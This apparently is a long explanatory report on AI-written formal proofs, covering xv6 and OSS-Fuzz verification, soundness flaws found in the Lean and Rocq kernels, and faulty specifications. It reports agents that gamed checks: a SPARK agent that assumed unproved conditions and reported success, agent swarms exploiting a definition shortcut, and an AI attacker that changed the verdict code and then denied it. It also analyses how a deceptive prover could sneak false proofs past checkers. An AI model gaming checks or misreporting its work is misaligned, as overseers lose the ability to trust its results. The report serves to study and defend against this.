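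The theorem also covers several other commands and some ways to combine them. For example, a user can save the word "again" in a file, switch the machine off and on, and search the file for the letter "a". If no error occurs, the theorem allows the system to print only "again".

The theorem does not restrict the system's output after certain commands. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, the system overwrites its own shell, the program that reads the user's commands. The theorem allows any output after that, although the kernel still protects its own memory. The user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. That program may print anything until the next restart, but it can modify only files that were already open when it started. After the restart, the full theorem applies again.

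The theorem restricts which outputs the kernel may produce but doesn't require any, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds, but they tested only one session, which doesn't rule out a freeze in another.

### What people did, and what the proof leaves out

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the project themselves. They laid out the framework for the agents in substantial detail and were closely involved in designing the intermediate layers, abstractions and specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. Rocq checked the proofs, so the two didn't have to read them, but they did have to make sure that the final theorem was meaningful.

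This division of labour matters for claims about how far AI can automate verification. Both men are operating-systems researchers with unusually deep expertise, and Kaashoek helped create xv6. The work took them 102 days with a team of agents. A company whose programmers have never written a formal specification would probably take longer, even with the same models.

The proof has important gaps. It doesn't cover progress, so a process could wait forever for its turn. It also doesn't rule out information leaks. The kernel stops one process from corrupting another's memory, but secrets could still leak between processes, for example through how the kernel allocates resources.

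The remaining gap is the trusted base, which includes Rocq and the mathematical model of the computer. For the processor cores, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a description from RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V processor standard. They wrote their own models of the shared memory, the disk controller and the other devices. If a real device behaves in a way that its model excludes, the theorem may not hold on that machine.

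Errors in such models do occur. Besides 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel, the project found a bug in the RISC-V description and another in the software that translates the description into Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the description before relying on it. A proof exposes this kind of error only if it blocks the proof. If a mistake in a model makes the hardware look better behaved than it is, the proof can succeed without anybody noticing the mistake.

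### From tests to theorems

Zeldovich also co-wrote, with fourteen others, the October 2026 study by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The study proved a single kind of property about many programs, whereas the xv6 project proved many properties of one program.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points, short functions that pass raw data to the library. For a library that reads pictures, an entry point might look like this:

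```
def entry_point(data):
    picture = read_picture(data)
    if picture is not None:
        assert picture.width > 0
```

The fuzzer repeatedly calls this function with generated inputs and reports a bug if the program crashes or the assertion fails. The test already contains most of a specification, because it defines which code to run and what counts as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem turned the test into a theorem by replacing the generated inputs with all inputs up to a certain size.

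According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each entry point that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

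Suppose the picture library reads a number n from the file and then copies the next n bytes into a space that holds 256. The proof has to establish that n is at most 256 whenever the program reaches that line. This is easy if the code checks n first. Without that check, the proof can't be completed, because a file with n = 300 would overflow the space. A fuzzer would find the bug only if it generated a file that passed every earlier check and also had n above 256.

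Attempted proofs exposed several hundred bugs of this sort, all of which fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the widely used XML format. Claude also wrote fixes for the bugs it found. The proofs for those libraries cover the corrected code, so users benefit only once the maintainers accept the fixes and the users install them.

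The approach also saves people from writing a separate specification for every program. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier project in which the company defined once what counts as a correct translation from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean. AI then produced 1,276 verified translations, 350 times faster than by hand. That project involved no production software, whereas the OSS-Fuzz libraries are in everyday use and their maintainers had already written the tests.

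### How much the 239 proofs cover

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the libraries total about 180 million lines. This is almost 14 times the length of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but the lower total fits much better with OpenNET's figure of about 600,000 lines per program, which gives 143 million lines for 239 programs.

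The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, each running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux. It doesn't cover errors caused by running several threads at once, loading libraries while the program runs, or hardware faults. It also doesn't cover library functions that the entry point never reaches, even though an application can call them.

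The restriction to RISC-V matters because most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces different instructions, so a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't apply to the x86 version. Many mistakes in the source would show up in both versions, so the proof is still good evidence about the x86 program, but not a guarantee.

Researchers are already working on this limitation. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does as it runs one x86 program, including the standard C library inside it. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with expert guidance to model the x86 instruction set, which is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

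The 239 entry points are also a small part of OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic has tested its models' ability to attack software on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand of the project's repositories. If both figures describe the same collection of entry points, the proofs cover 3% to 4% of it. Anthropic also published specifications for some entry points that Claude could not prove, so its success on the 239 doesn't mean it would succeed on an arbitrary library.

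The attack tests show why the remaining entry points matter. Across one run on each, Claude Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels. It also took complete control of what the program did next on ten fully patched targets.

Programmers can get some of the benefit with much less work by having a model rewrite part of a program in Lean and look for errors there. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for a software kit for building agents, and the model proposed 16 code changes that fixed bugs.

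Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say it doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" A proof about the Lean version applies to the real program only if the two behave alike, and the model that wrote the Lean version may have left something out. The proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries avoid this problem because they are about the compiled programs themselves.

### What the proofs cost

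AI has made proofs much longer while reducing the human time they take. The table compares the three projects. The estimates of human time assume eight-hour days, and that Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked all 102 days. For the libraries, they assume all fifteen authors worked full-time for four weeks.

| | seL4 | xv6 | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly (8,725 instructions) | 239 programs, with about 18,000 instructions in a typical one |
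| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 180 million |
| Proof per line of code | 23 lines | 240 lines | – |
| Proof per instruction | – | 183 lines | about 33 lines |
| Human time | 20 person-years | 102 days for two people | a few weeks for fifteen people |
| Human time per line of code | half a day | 15 minutes | – |
| Human time per instruction | – | 11 minutes | about 2 seconds |

On these assumptions, each line of xv6 took about a sixteenth as much human time as a line of seL4, but ten times as much proof. Some of the extra length comes from reasoning about individual machine instructions instead of C. When people wrote the proofs, every additional line took expert time, so they had good reason to keep proofs short. An AI system can write longer, more tedious proofs that nobody has to read.

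The libraries took far less proof and human time per instruction than xv6 did, partly because the property is weaker and each program runs on a single thread. Many of the programs probably also contain the same standard functions, so some code may be counted several times in the figure of two seconds per instruction.

The comparison with seL4 leaves out the price of running the models, which replaces part of the cost of experts' time. It also doesn't account for differences in value among the three guarantees. The seL4 team proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires, whereas a picture library proved never to crash could still get every picture wrong.

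### The properties that AI has proved

Absence of crashes is the easiest of these properties to specify, because it means roughly the same thing for every program. It is also useful on its own, since attackers often exploit memory errors to take control of a computer. If an entry point contains an assertion, the theorem can also state that the assertion always holds. For a test that compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, proving the theorem shows that the two always match.

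Isolation limits what one program can do to another or to the kernel. The xv6 theorem guarantees that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory, even one an attacker wrote to do so. This guarantee is closer to what people would want from software that has to contain an AI agent, though xv6 is a teaching system that few people would deploy.

A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved this for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, using the published standard for the zlib format as the specification. A program that returns its input unchanged would not meet that specification, though it would satisfy Morrison's zlib theorem.

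Functional correctness is harder to prove when nobody has written a precise standard. Anthropic and Theorem also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the most widely used interpreter. Python has no official formal specification, so the proof depends on a formal description of CPython's behaviour being right. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, around 850, were all in known edge cases.

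In each case, the software's required behavior could be described without mentioning anyone's intentions. None of the theorems concerns the judgement or aims of an AI system, even though Claude wrote most of the proofs. If an AI agent used the xv6 console in place of a person, the theorem would still guarantee that `echo hello world` prints only the right words, but it would not prevent the agent from typing `echo xx > /sh` and destroying the shell.

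## Whether a small proof checker can be trusted against a powerful prover

People can rely on Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries only because Rocq's kernel checked them. But a model that can write such proofs may also be able to find a flaw in the kernel and use it to get a false proof accepted. A single flaw that lets the model prove a contradiction is enough for it to prove any statement, including that a dangerous program is safe.

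### Keeping the checker small

All the main proof assistants let any program search for a proof but allow only the kernel to approve a step. An early example was LCF, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how Milner designed the programming language ML for this purpose. A program written in ML can create a "theorem" only by calling one of a few functions in the kernel. One function might take the theorems "if p then q" and "p" and return the theorem "q". If a faulty tactic calls it with "if p then q" and "r", the call fails and produces no theorem. Every theorem therefore comes from a chain of permitted steps, and the system doesn't have to store the chain. Isabelle, which Paulson created, and the proof assistant HOL Light both work this way.

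Lean and Rocq instead write out each proof in full as data, so anyone can check it again on another computer with software that somebody else wrote. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s.

Paulson considers stored proofs a waste of memory and compares them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He also objects to how much the kernels of these systems contain. Isabelle builds recursive functions and data types outside its kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in their definitions can't create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data types, which saves tedious work but means that more code has to be correct.

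Kernels vary widely in size. The Metamath checker that Omohundro cites has 350 lines of Python, and HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of OCaml. Lean's has a few thousand lines of C++, while Rocq's has tens of thousands of lines of OCaml.

### What else has to be right

A kernel with correct source code can still give a wrong answer when it runs, because it depends on a compiler, the processor, and usually a runtime (the software that manages a program's memory). The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib. Lean also uses the GMP library to calculate with very large numbers. According to release notes from Lean (2026), GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

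Users also have to trust Lean's logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory. Mathematicians responded with more careful axioms for sets and with type theory, on which Lean is based. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended with some axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent.

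As Kang and Kim explain, a safety claim requires only consistency from the logic. Suppose a consistent logic proved that a program never deletes files, but some input made it delete them. The program would reach the deletion in finitely many steps, and the logic could prove what happens at each one. It would then prove both that the program never deletes files and that it does, so it would be inconsistent after all.

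Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so users have to assume that it is consistent. This is probably the safest assumption in the trusted base. The flaws researchers found in 2026 were in programs, not in the logic.

### The flaws found in 2026

In March, a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for flaws in proof checkers. The search found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq's kernel and none in Lean's official one. That was encouraging for Lean, but an unsuccessful search can't establish that a checker accepts no false proof, because that is a claim about every possible input.

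In July, Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture revealed a more serious flaw. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a flaw in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. The kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had dropped, but it had an unrelated flaw, and the proof was built to get past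 both checkers.

The developers of nanoda had fixed its flaw shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such flaws. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day.

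They then looked for more flaws with the help of Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. By 21 August they had fixed at least eight flaws that could let a false proof through.

| Release with the fix | What was wrong | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel failed to check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Harmless if the kernel ran in a separate process from the submitted code |
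| 28 July | The kernel dropped part of a nested data type before checking it | lean4lean, another checker, had the same flaw; nanoda didn't |
| 10 August | Three further programming mistakes | nanoda caught all three |
| 21 August | An answer could depend on which questions the kernel had answered earlier | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | nanoda also accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably didn't have the flaw |
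| 21 August | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

According to Lean's September release notes, exploiting any of the three flaws fixed on 21 August takes a deliberately constructed input. The flaws give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith, but a powerful prover rewarded for getting proofs accepted might well construct such an input.

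False proofs can also get around the kernel. In September 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a very short "proof" that Lean appeared to accept. Lean can optionally rely on the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. For one operation on text, the compiled code and the operation's mathematical definition gave different answers, and Trail of Bits used the difference to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error in about three hours and corrected the mismatch within five days.

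### Checking a proof from a stranger

Users can expose the false Fermat proof by having Lean list the axioms the proof uses. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, but this one used a fourth, which assumes that the compiled code can be trusted. Lean's developers recommend this check as one of several defences when handling proofs from untrusted sources.

Another safeguard is to compare the theorem with a fixed reference. The user writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves that exact statement. The comparison has to include the definitions the statement uses. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), one group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. Even a perfect comparison doesn't help if the reference is misleading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits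 of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got a false version of a famous conjecture past six kernel checks that way.

The kernel should also run in isolation. A Lean project can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program could change the kernel's memory or write a file of supposedly checked theorems. After the Collatz incident, some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker could still write the file directly. Comparator instead has the kernel recheck the proof in its own process. According to Lean's August release notes, three of the five definite soundness flaws fixed by 10 August couldn't affect people who used comparator.

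LCF-style systems are weaker here because the kernel and the tactics normally run in one process, separated only by the programming language. This is a good argument for stored proofs, even though they use more memory.

The same precautions work for other proof assistants. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write Rocq proofs and a separate auditing process checks that they haven't changed the lemma or bypassed its proof. But nobody has verified the auditing script, so it is also part of the trusted base.

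### When several checkers are better than one

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command can check a proof with all of them. How much this helps depends on whether their flaws are independent.

Suppose a checker accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs that people write by mistake. If another checker has the same error rate and its errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. More generally, for checkers A and B:

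P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)

If B has the same flaw as A, the last factor can be close to 1, and B adds almost no protection. Checkers for the same logic can easily share flaws. Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because its treatment of those data types was copied from the official kernel.

These error rates apply to accidental errors. A prover trying to deceive the checkers can search for a proof that all of them accept, as long as it can find a flaw in each. The Collatz disproof shows that one proof can exploit unrelated flaws.

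Different provers also have different abilities. Suppose a weak prover has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given checker, a strong prover has a 90% chance, and users think they are equally likely to face either. A single checker then fails with probability 45.5%. Multiplying this figure five times would suggest that five checkers all fail only 2% of the time. The correct figure is about 30%, because a prover that can fool one checker is probably strong enough to fool the rest:

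½ × 0.01⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.295

This calculation assumes that the prover can combine the flaws in one proof, which won't always be possible. Extra checkers still help in this example, but much less than they would if their failures were independent. Against the strong prover alone, all five checkers fail 59% of the time.

Paulson wrote in July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes that OpenAI had helped to find. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for flaws, so they show that a second checker could protect an unsuspecting user, but not that one ever has.

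### Proving a checker correct

Developers can prove that one checker is sound instead of adding more that might have flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

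Con-leche also checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and uses 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The theorem doesn't cover Lean's compiler or runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept a false proof.

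This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A flaw in that kernel would undermine the theorem only if Claude's proof depended on the flaw. Users can reduce this risk by checking the proof with other kernels, though this helps less if the kernels share a flaw.

Verus and Dafny need a different remedy, because they rely on a large automated solver. When a solver reports that no input breaks the specification, there is nothing for the user to inspect. But the solver can also produce a certificate, a list of steps that a small program can check. Suppose the solver says that no values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

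- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. If x were false, the first condition would require y to be true and the second would require it to be false, so x must be true. But then the last two conditions require y to be both true and false.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, build formally verified checkers for certificates of solver answers. The agents changed the solver Z3 to produce these certificates, and the checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed to verify 20 pieces of software. The checking took about as long as Verus's own work. Seventeen of the 20 pieces were small examples and the other three were the new checkers themselves, so the result may not carry over to arbitrary software. The project also found soundness flaws in five solvers, including Z3, and in three existing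 proof checkers.

Most of the weak points were in the code surrounding the proved code. One component checked that a query to the solver had the right meaning, and another checked the solver's answer. The two components parsed a specially written name differently, so a false proof passed both checks. The agents' own tests had all passed, and only an independent reviewer found the problem. In another case, someone could swap two instructions in a proved checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, and the changed program still passed verification. The agents later extended the proof to cover which verdict the checker prints.

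Philipp then tested the whole system with deliberate defects. The checkers stopped all 44 defects aimed at certificates or at the translation into solver questions. But 14 of the 17 aimed at the surrounding process, such as edits to the specification or tests that checked nothing, got through at first. After repairs, none of the 17 got through, though new variants might. One AI attacker changed the code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

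### What repairs can achieve

None of these defences ends Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. But repairing a checker is far more useful than repairing an ordinary program, because it protects every later proof on any subject. The Collatz exploit is now part of a public collection of tests for Lean kernels. Users can also recheck old proofs after a repair, and any proof that depended on the flaw will fail.

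If a kernel's design stays fixed, repairs should eventually eliminate its flaws. Suppose it starts with ten flaws and each repair has a 10% chance of introducing another. On average, developers will need about 11 repairs to remove all the flaws, including the new ones. Real repairs can also be incomplete. Lean's developers fixed the faulty test for propositions, then found an old copy of it elsewhere in the kernel.

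New features also bring new flaws. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4 added nested data types to the kernel, which the existing soundness proof didn't cover, and the Collatz flaw was in that addition. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel, and Breitner is updating con-leche and its proof to match. A simpler logic, which Paulson recommends, may be better for a checker that guards dangerous actions, even though it makes proofs longer. His "ultimate" choice is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

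The defences also have to keep working as AI-written proofs get longer. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some mathematicians are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to projects of this size. Without better tools, very long proofs could therefore get fewer independent checks than shorter ones.

The larger risk comes from a prover that is much better at finding flaws in the checker than the people and AI systems that repair them, because developers can fix only the flaws they know about. Kumar published the Collatz disproof, and a solution to such a famous problem was bound to attract attention. A deceptive prover would have no reason to publish its exploit, and could use it on a routine lemma about memory addresses that nobody would think to question. If developers found the flaw later, they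 could recheck the stored proof and discover the deception. That would be enough to correct a mathematical library, but too late if the proof had already allowed an AI agent to take an irreversible action.

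## Whether the specification says what people meant

A flawless proof checker would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that is supposed to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification's writer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

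The repair is easy to get wrong too. If the new condition is that every item in the input appears in the output and vice versa, it still allows a program to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The right condition is that every value appears the same number of times in both lists.

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example from mathematics, a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

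Buzzard's statement is too strong to prove, so failed attempts would probably reveal the mistake. The proof of the sorting specification succeeds without revealing that the specification is too weak.

### Mistakes by experts

Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, among the reference specifications that people had written for 161 short functions. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. In 48 cases the author had expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean, most often by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, an author might require that every position i is inside the list and holds a positive number. No program can meet this requirement, because some positions are outside any list. The other mistakes concerned meaning, and most often the author had misread the task description.

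Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude, the strongest of the three agents tested, proved a program correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. In 13 other entries, the specification was sound, but the English description allowed another reasonable reading, so the benchmark rejected valid answers.

Specialists in formal mathematics make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers. They reviewed every statement by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in the Lean statements for 11 of the 50 papers, and missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in seven of the papers themselves. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection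 of 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections for mistakes in formalisation.

A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume it did.

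A Lean proof may follow a different argument from the written proof, even when the main theorem is the same. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean code. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Lean's check establishes the theorem, but not every step of the written argument.

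### How well AI systems write specifications

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested AI systems on 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, gives a model a problem in English. The model writes one condition that defines the valid inputs and another that defines the correct outputs. Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is missing. The hidden tests check whether the specification:

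- accepts valid inputs, including sorted lists with repeated numbers;
- rejects invalid inputs, such as unsorted lists;
- accepts correct outputs, including −1 for a missing number;
- rejects wrong outputs, such as the position of a later copy of the number.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. Each problem has 234 tests on average, and a specification counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

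| Model | Passed all tests | Accepted all valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the columns comes from specifications that accept everything they should, but also something they shouldn't. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote such specifications for almost a fifth of the problems. Of 187 problems where its specification was wrong, it still solved 153 in Python. Some of the specification failures reflect unfamiliar notation, though, and the three weakest models often wrote specifications that didn't compile.

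Newer models still make many mistakes when writing specifications. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable Lean specification on the first attempt for 57.7% of 300 problems. They trained a much smaller open model using test results as part of the reward, and it reached 65.7%. When experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every automatic check, they confirmed 90.

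A model can write a worse specification if it is shown the program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a task description and C code that might contain a bug. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was too weak to expose the bug or that described the buggy behaviour as correct. The verifier then approved the program. Better prompting reduced the problem but didn't remove it, which is a good reason to write the specification before the code.

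### Defects that survived proof

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but the software still had serious defects.

In the SSH program, the agent combined the inputs to each encryption key in the wrong order. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake worked but the first encrypted message failed. No proof covered the order because nobody had specified it. In the implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, a function always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

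The proofs for both programs established only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows. The defects are therefore examples of a missing specification rather than a misstated one. ARIA's sketch for SSH requires the program to follow the published standard, which would rule out the wrong key order if somebody translated the standard correctly into a formal specification.

The agent also got around a weak check by adding instructions that told the prover to assume conditions the agent couldn't prove, then reported success. Philipp caught this and banned it. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from verification. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions outright, because code that handles network connections sometimes needs them.

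Succinct, a cryptography company, had more trouble with misstated definitions when it used Claude to formalise 30 pages of arguments about zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude repeatedly put quantifiers in the wrong order. In formal notation, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" and "there is a key that opens every lock" differ mainly in the order of two symbols, but the second is a much stronger claim. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which makes a security theorem easier to prove but less useful.

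The project was still worthwhile. It exposed a real error in the paper. It also took only one to two times as long as writing the paper, while formalisation commonly takes ten times as long. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements. Dalal recommends that people write those by hand and leave the proofs to the model.

### Ways to catch a wrong specification

The easiest remedy is to test the specification on examples. It should accept every correct output and reject altered versions of it. Lahiri gives the example of a program that finds the items two lists have in common. Given the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], one specification for this program accepts an empty result as well as the correct one, [2, 3]. Expert reviewers had labelled that specification "strong" because it required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats.

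When a specification can't be run directly, a prover can try to show that it rejects a particular bad output. For the faulty sorting specification, the claim "an empty list is not an acceptable result for [3, 1, 2]" can't be proved, because the specification accepts the empty list. This method works well if somebody thinks of the right bad output. The tests must also check which inputs the specification accepts. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that classified every test output correctly but accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle.

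Examples can also settle what a user meant. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. The TiCoder system finds inputs for which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. According to Lahiri, this raised the rate at which developers correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84% in a study with 15 participants. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, their argument is about methods that must handle every possible case. A user can often resolve a particular ambiguity in seconds by answering a question.

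Independently restating a specification can reveal mistakes that nobody has written a test for. In claimcheck, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. The first model doesn't see the requirement because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the specification describes sorting. Amster and colleagues found that this method judged 88% to 93% of specifications correctly, depending on the language, averaging the rates for sound and faulty specifications. A single model that compared the requirement directly with the specification judged 80% to 84% correctly. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the advantage almost disappeared when the strongest model made the comparison.

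*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), proposes having a model write a specification in two deliberately different notations and accepting it only if a solver proves the versions equivalent. This is more reliable than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, because models repeat their mistakes. On one task, the most common wrong specification appeared 8 times in 30 attempts and the correct one only 5 times. The accepted specifications that allowed every correct test output caught 98.6% of buggy programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative.

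Neither kind of restatement can reveal a requirement that the user never mentioned. A person has to read the final statement even when nobody has to read the proof, so it helps to keep the statement short, which can be difficult. According to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the general theorem about the xv6 kernel depends on 795 definitions that take up 6,660 lines, not counting outside libraries. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof, but still a lot for a person to read carefully.

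Mathematicians also have to check that a formal statement says what they meant. Axiom, an AI company, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a random mistake in the definitions would tend to make such a deep theorem false. This reasoning applies poorly to software, where leaving a condition out of the specification usually makes the proof easier.

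AI systems can help check whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), includes an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, but its policy states that this is not expert review. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) reports that AI reviewers disagreed with one another in a project to formalise that branch of applied mathematics, and concludes that people can't simply delegate the review to them.

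### "Does not deceive the user"

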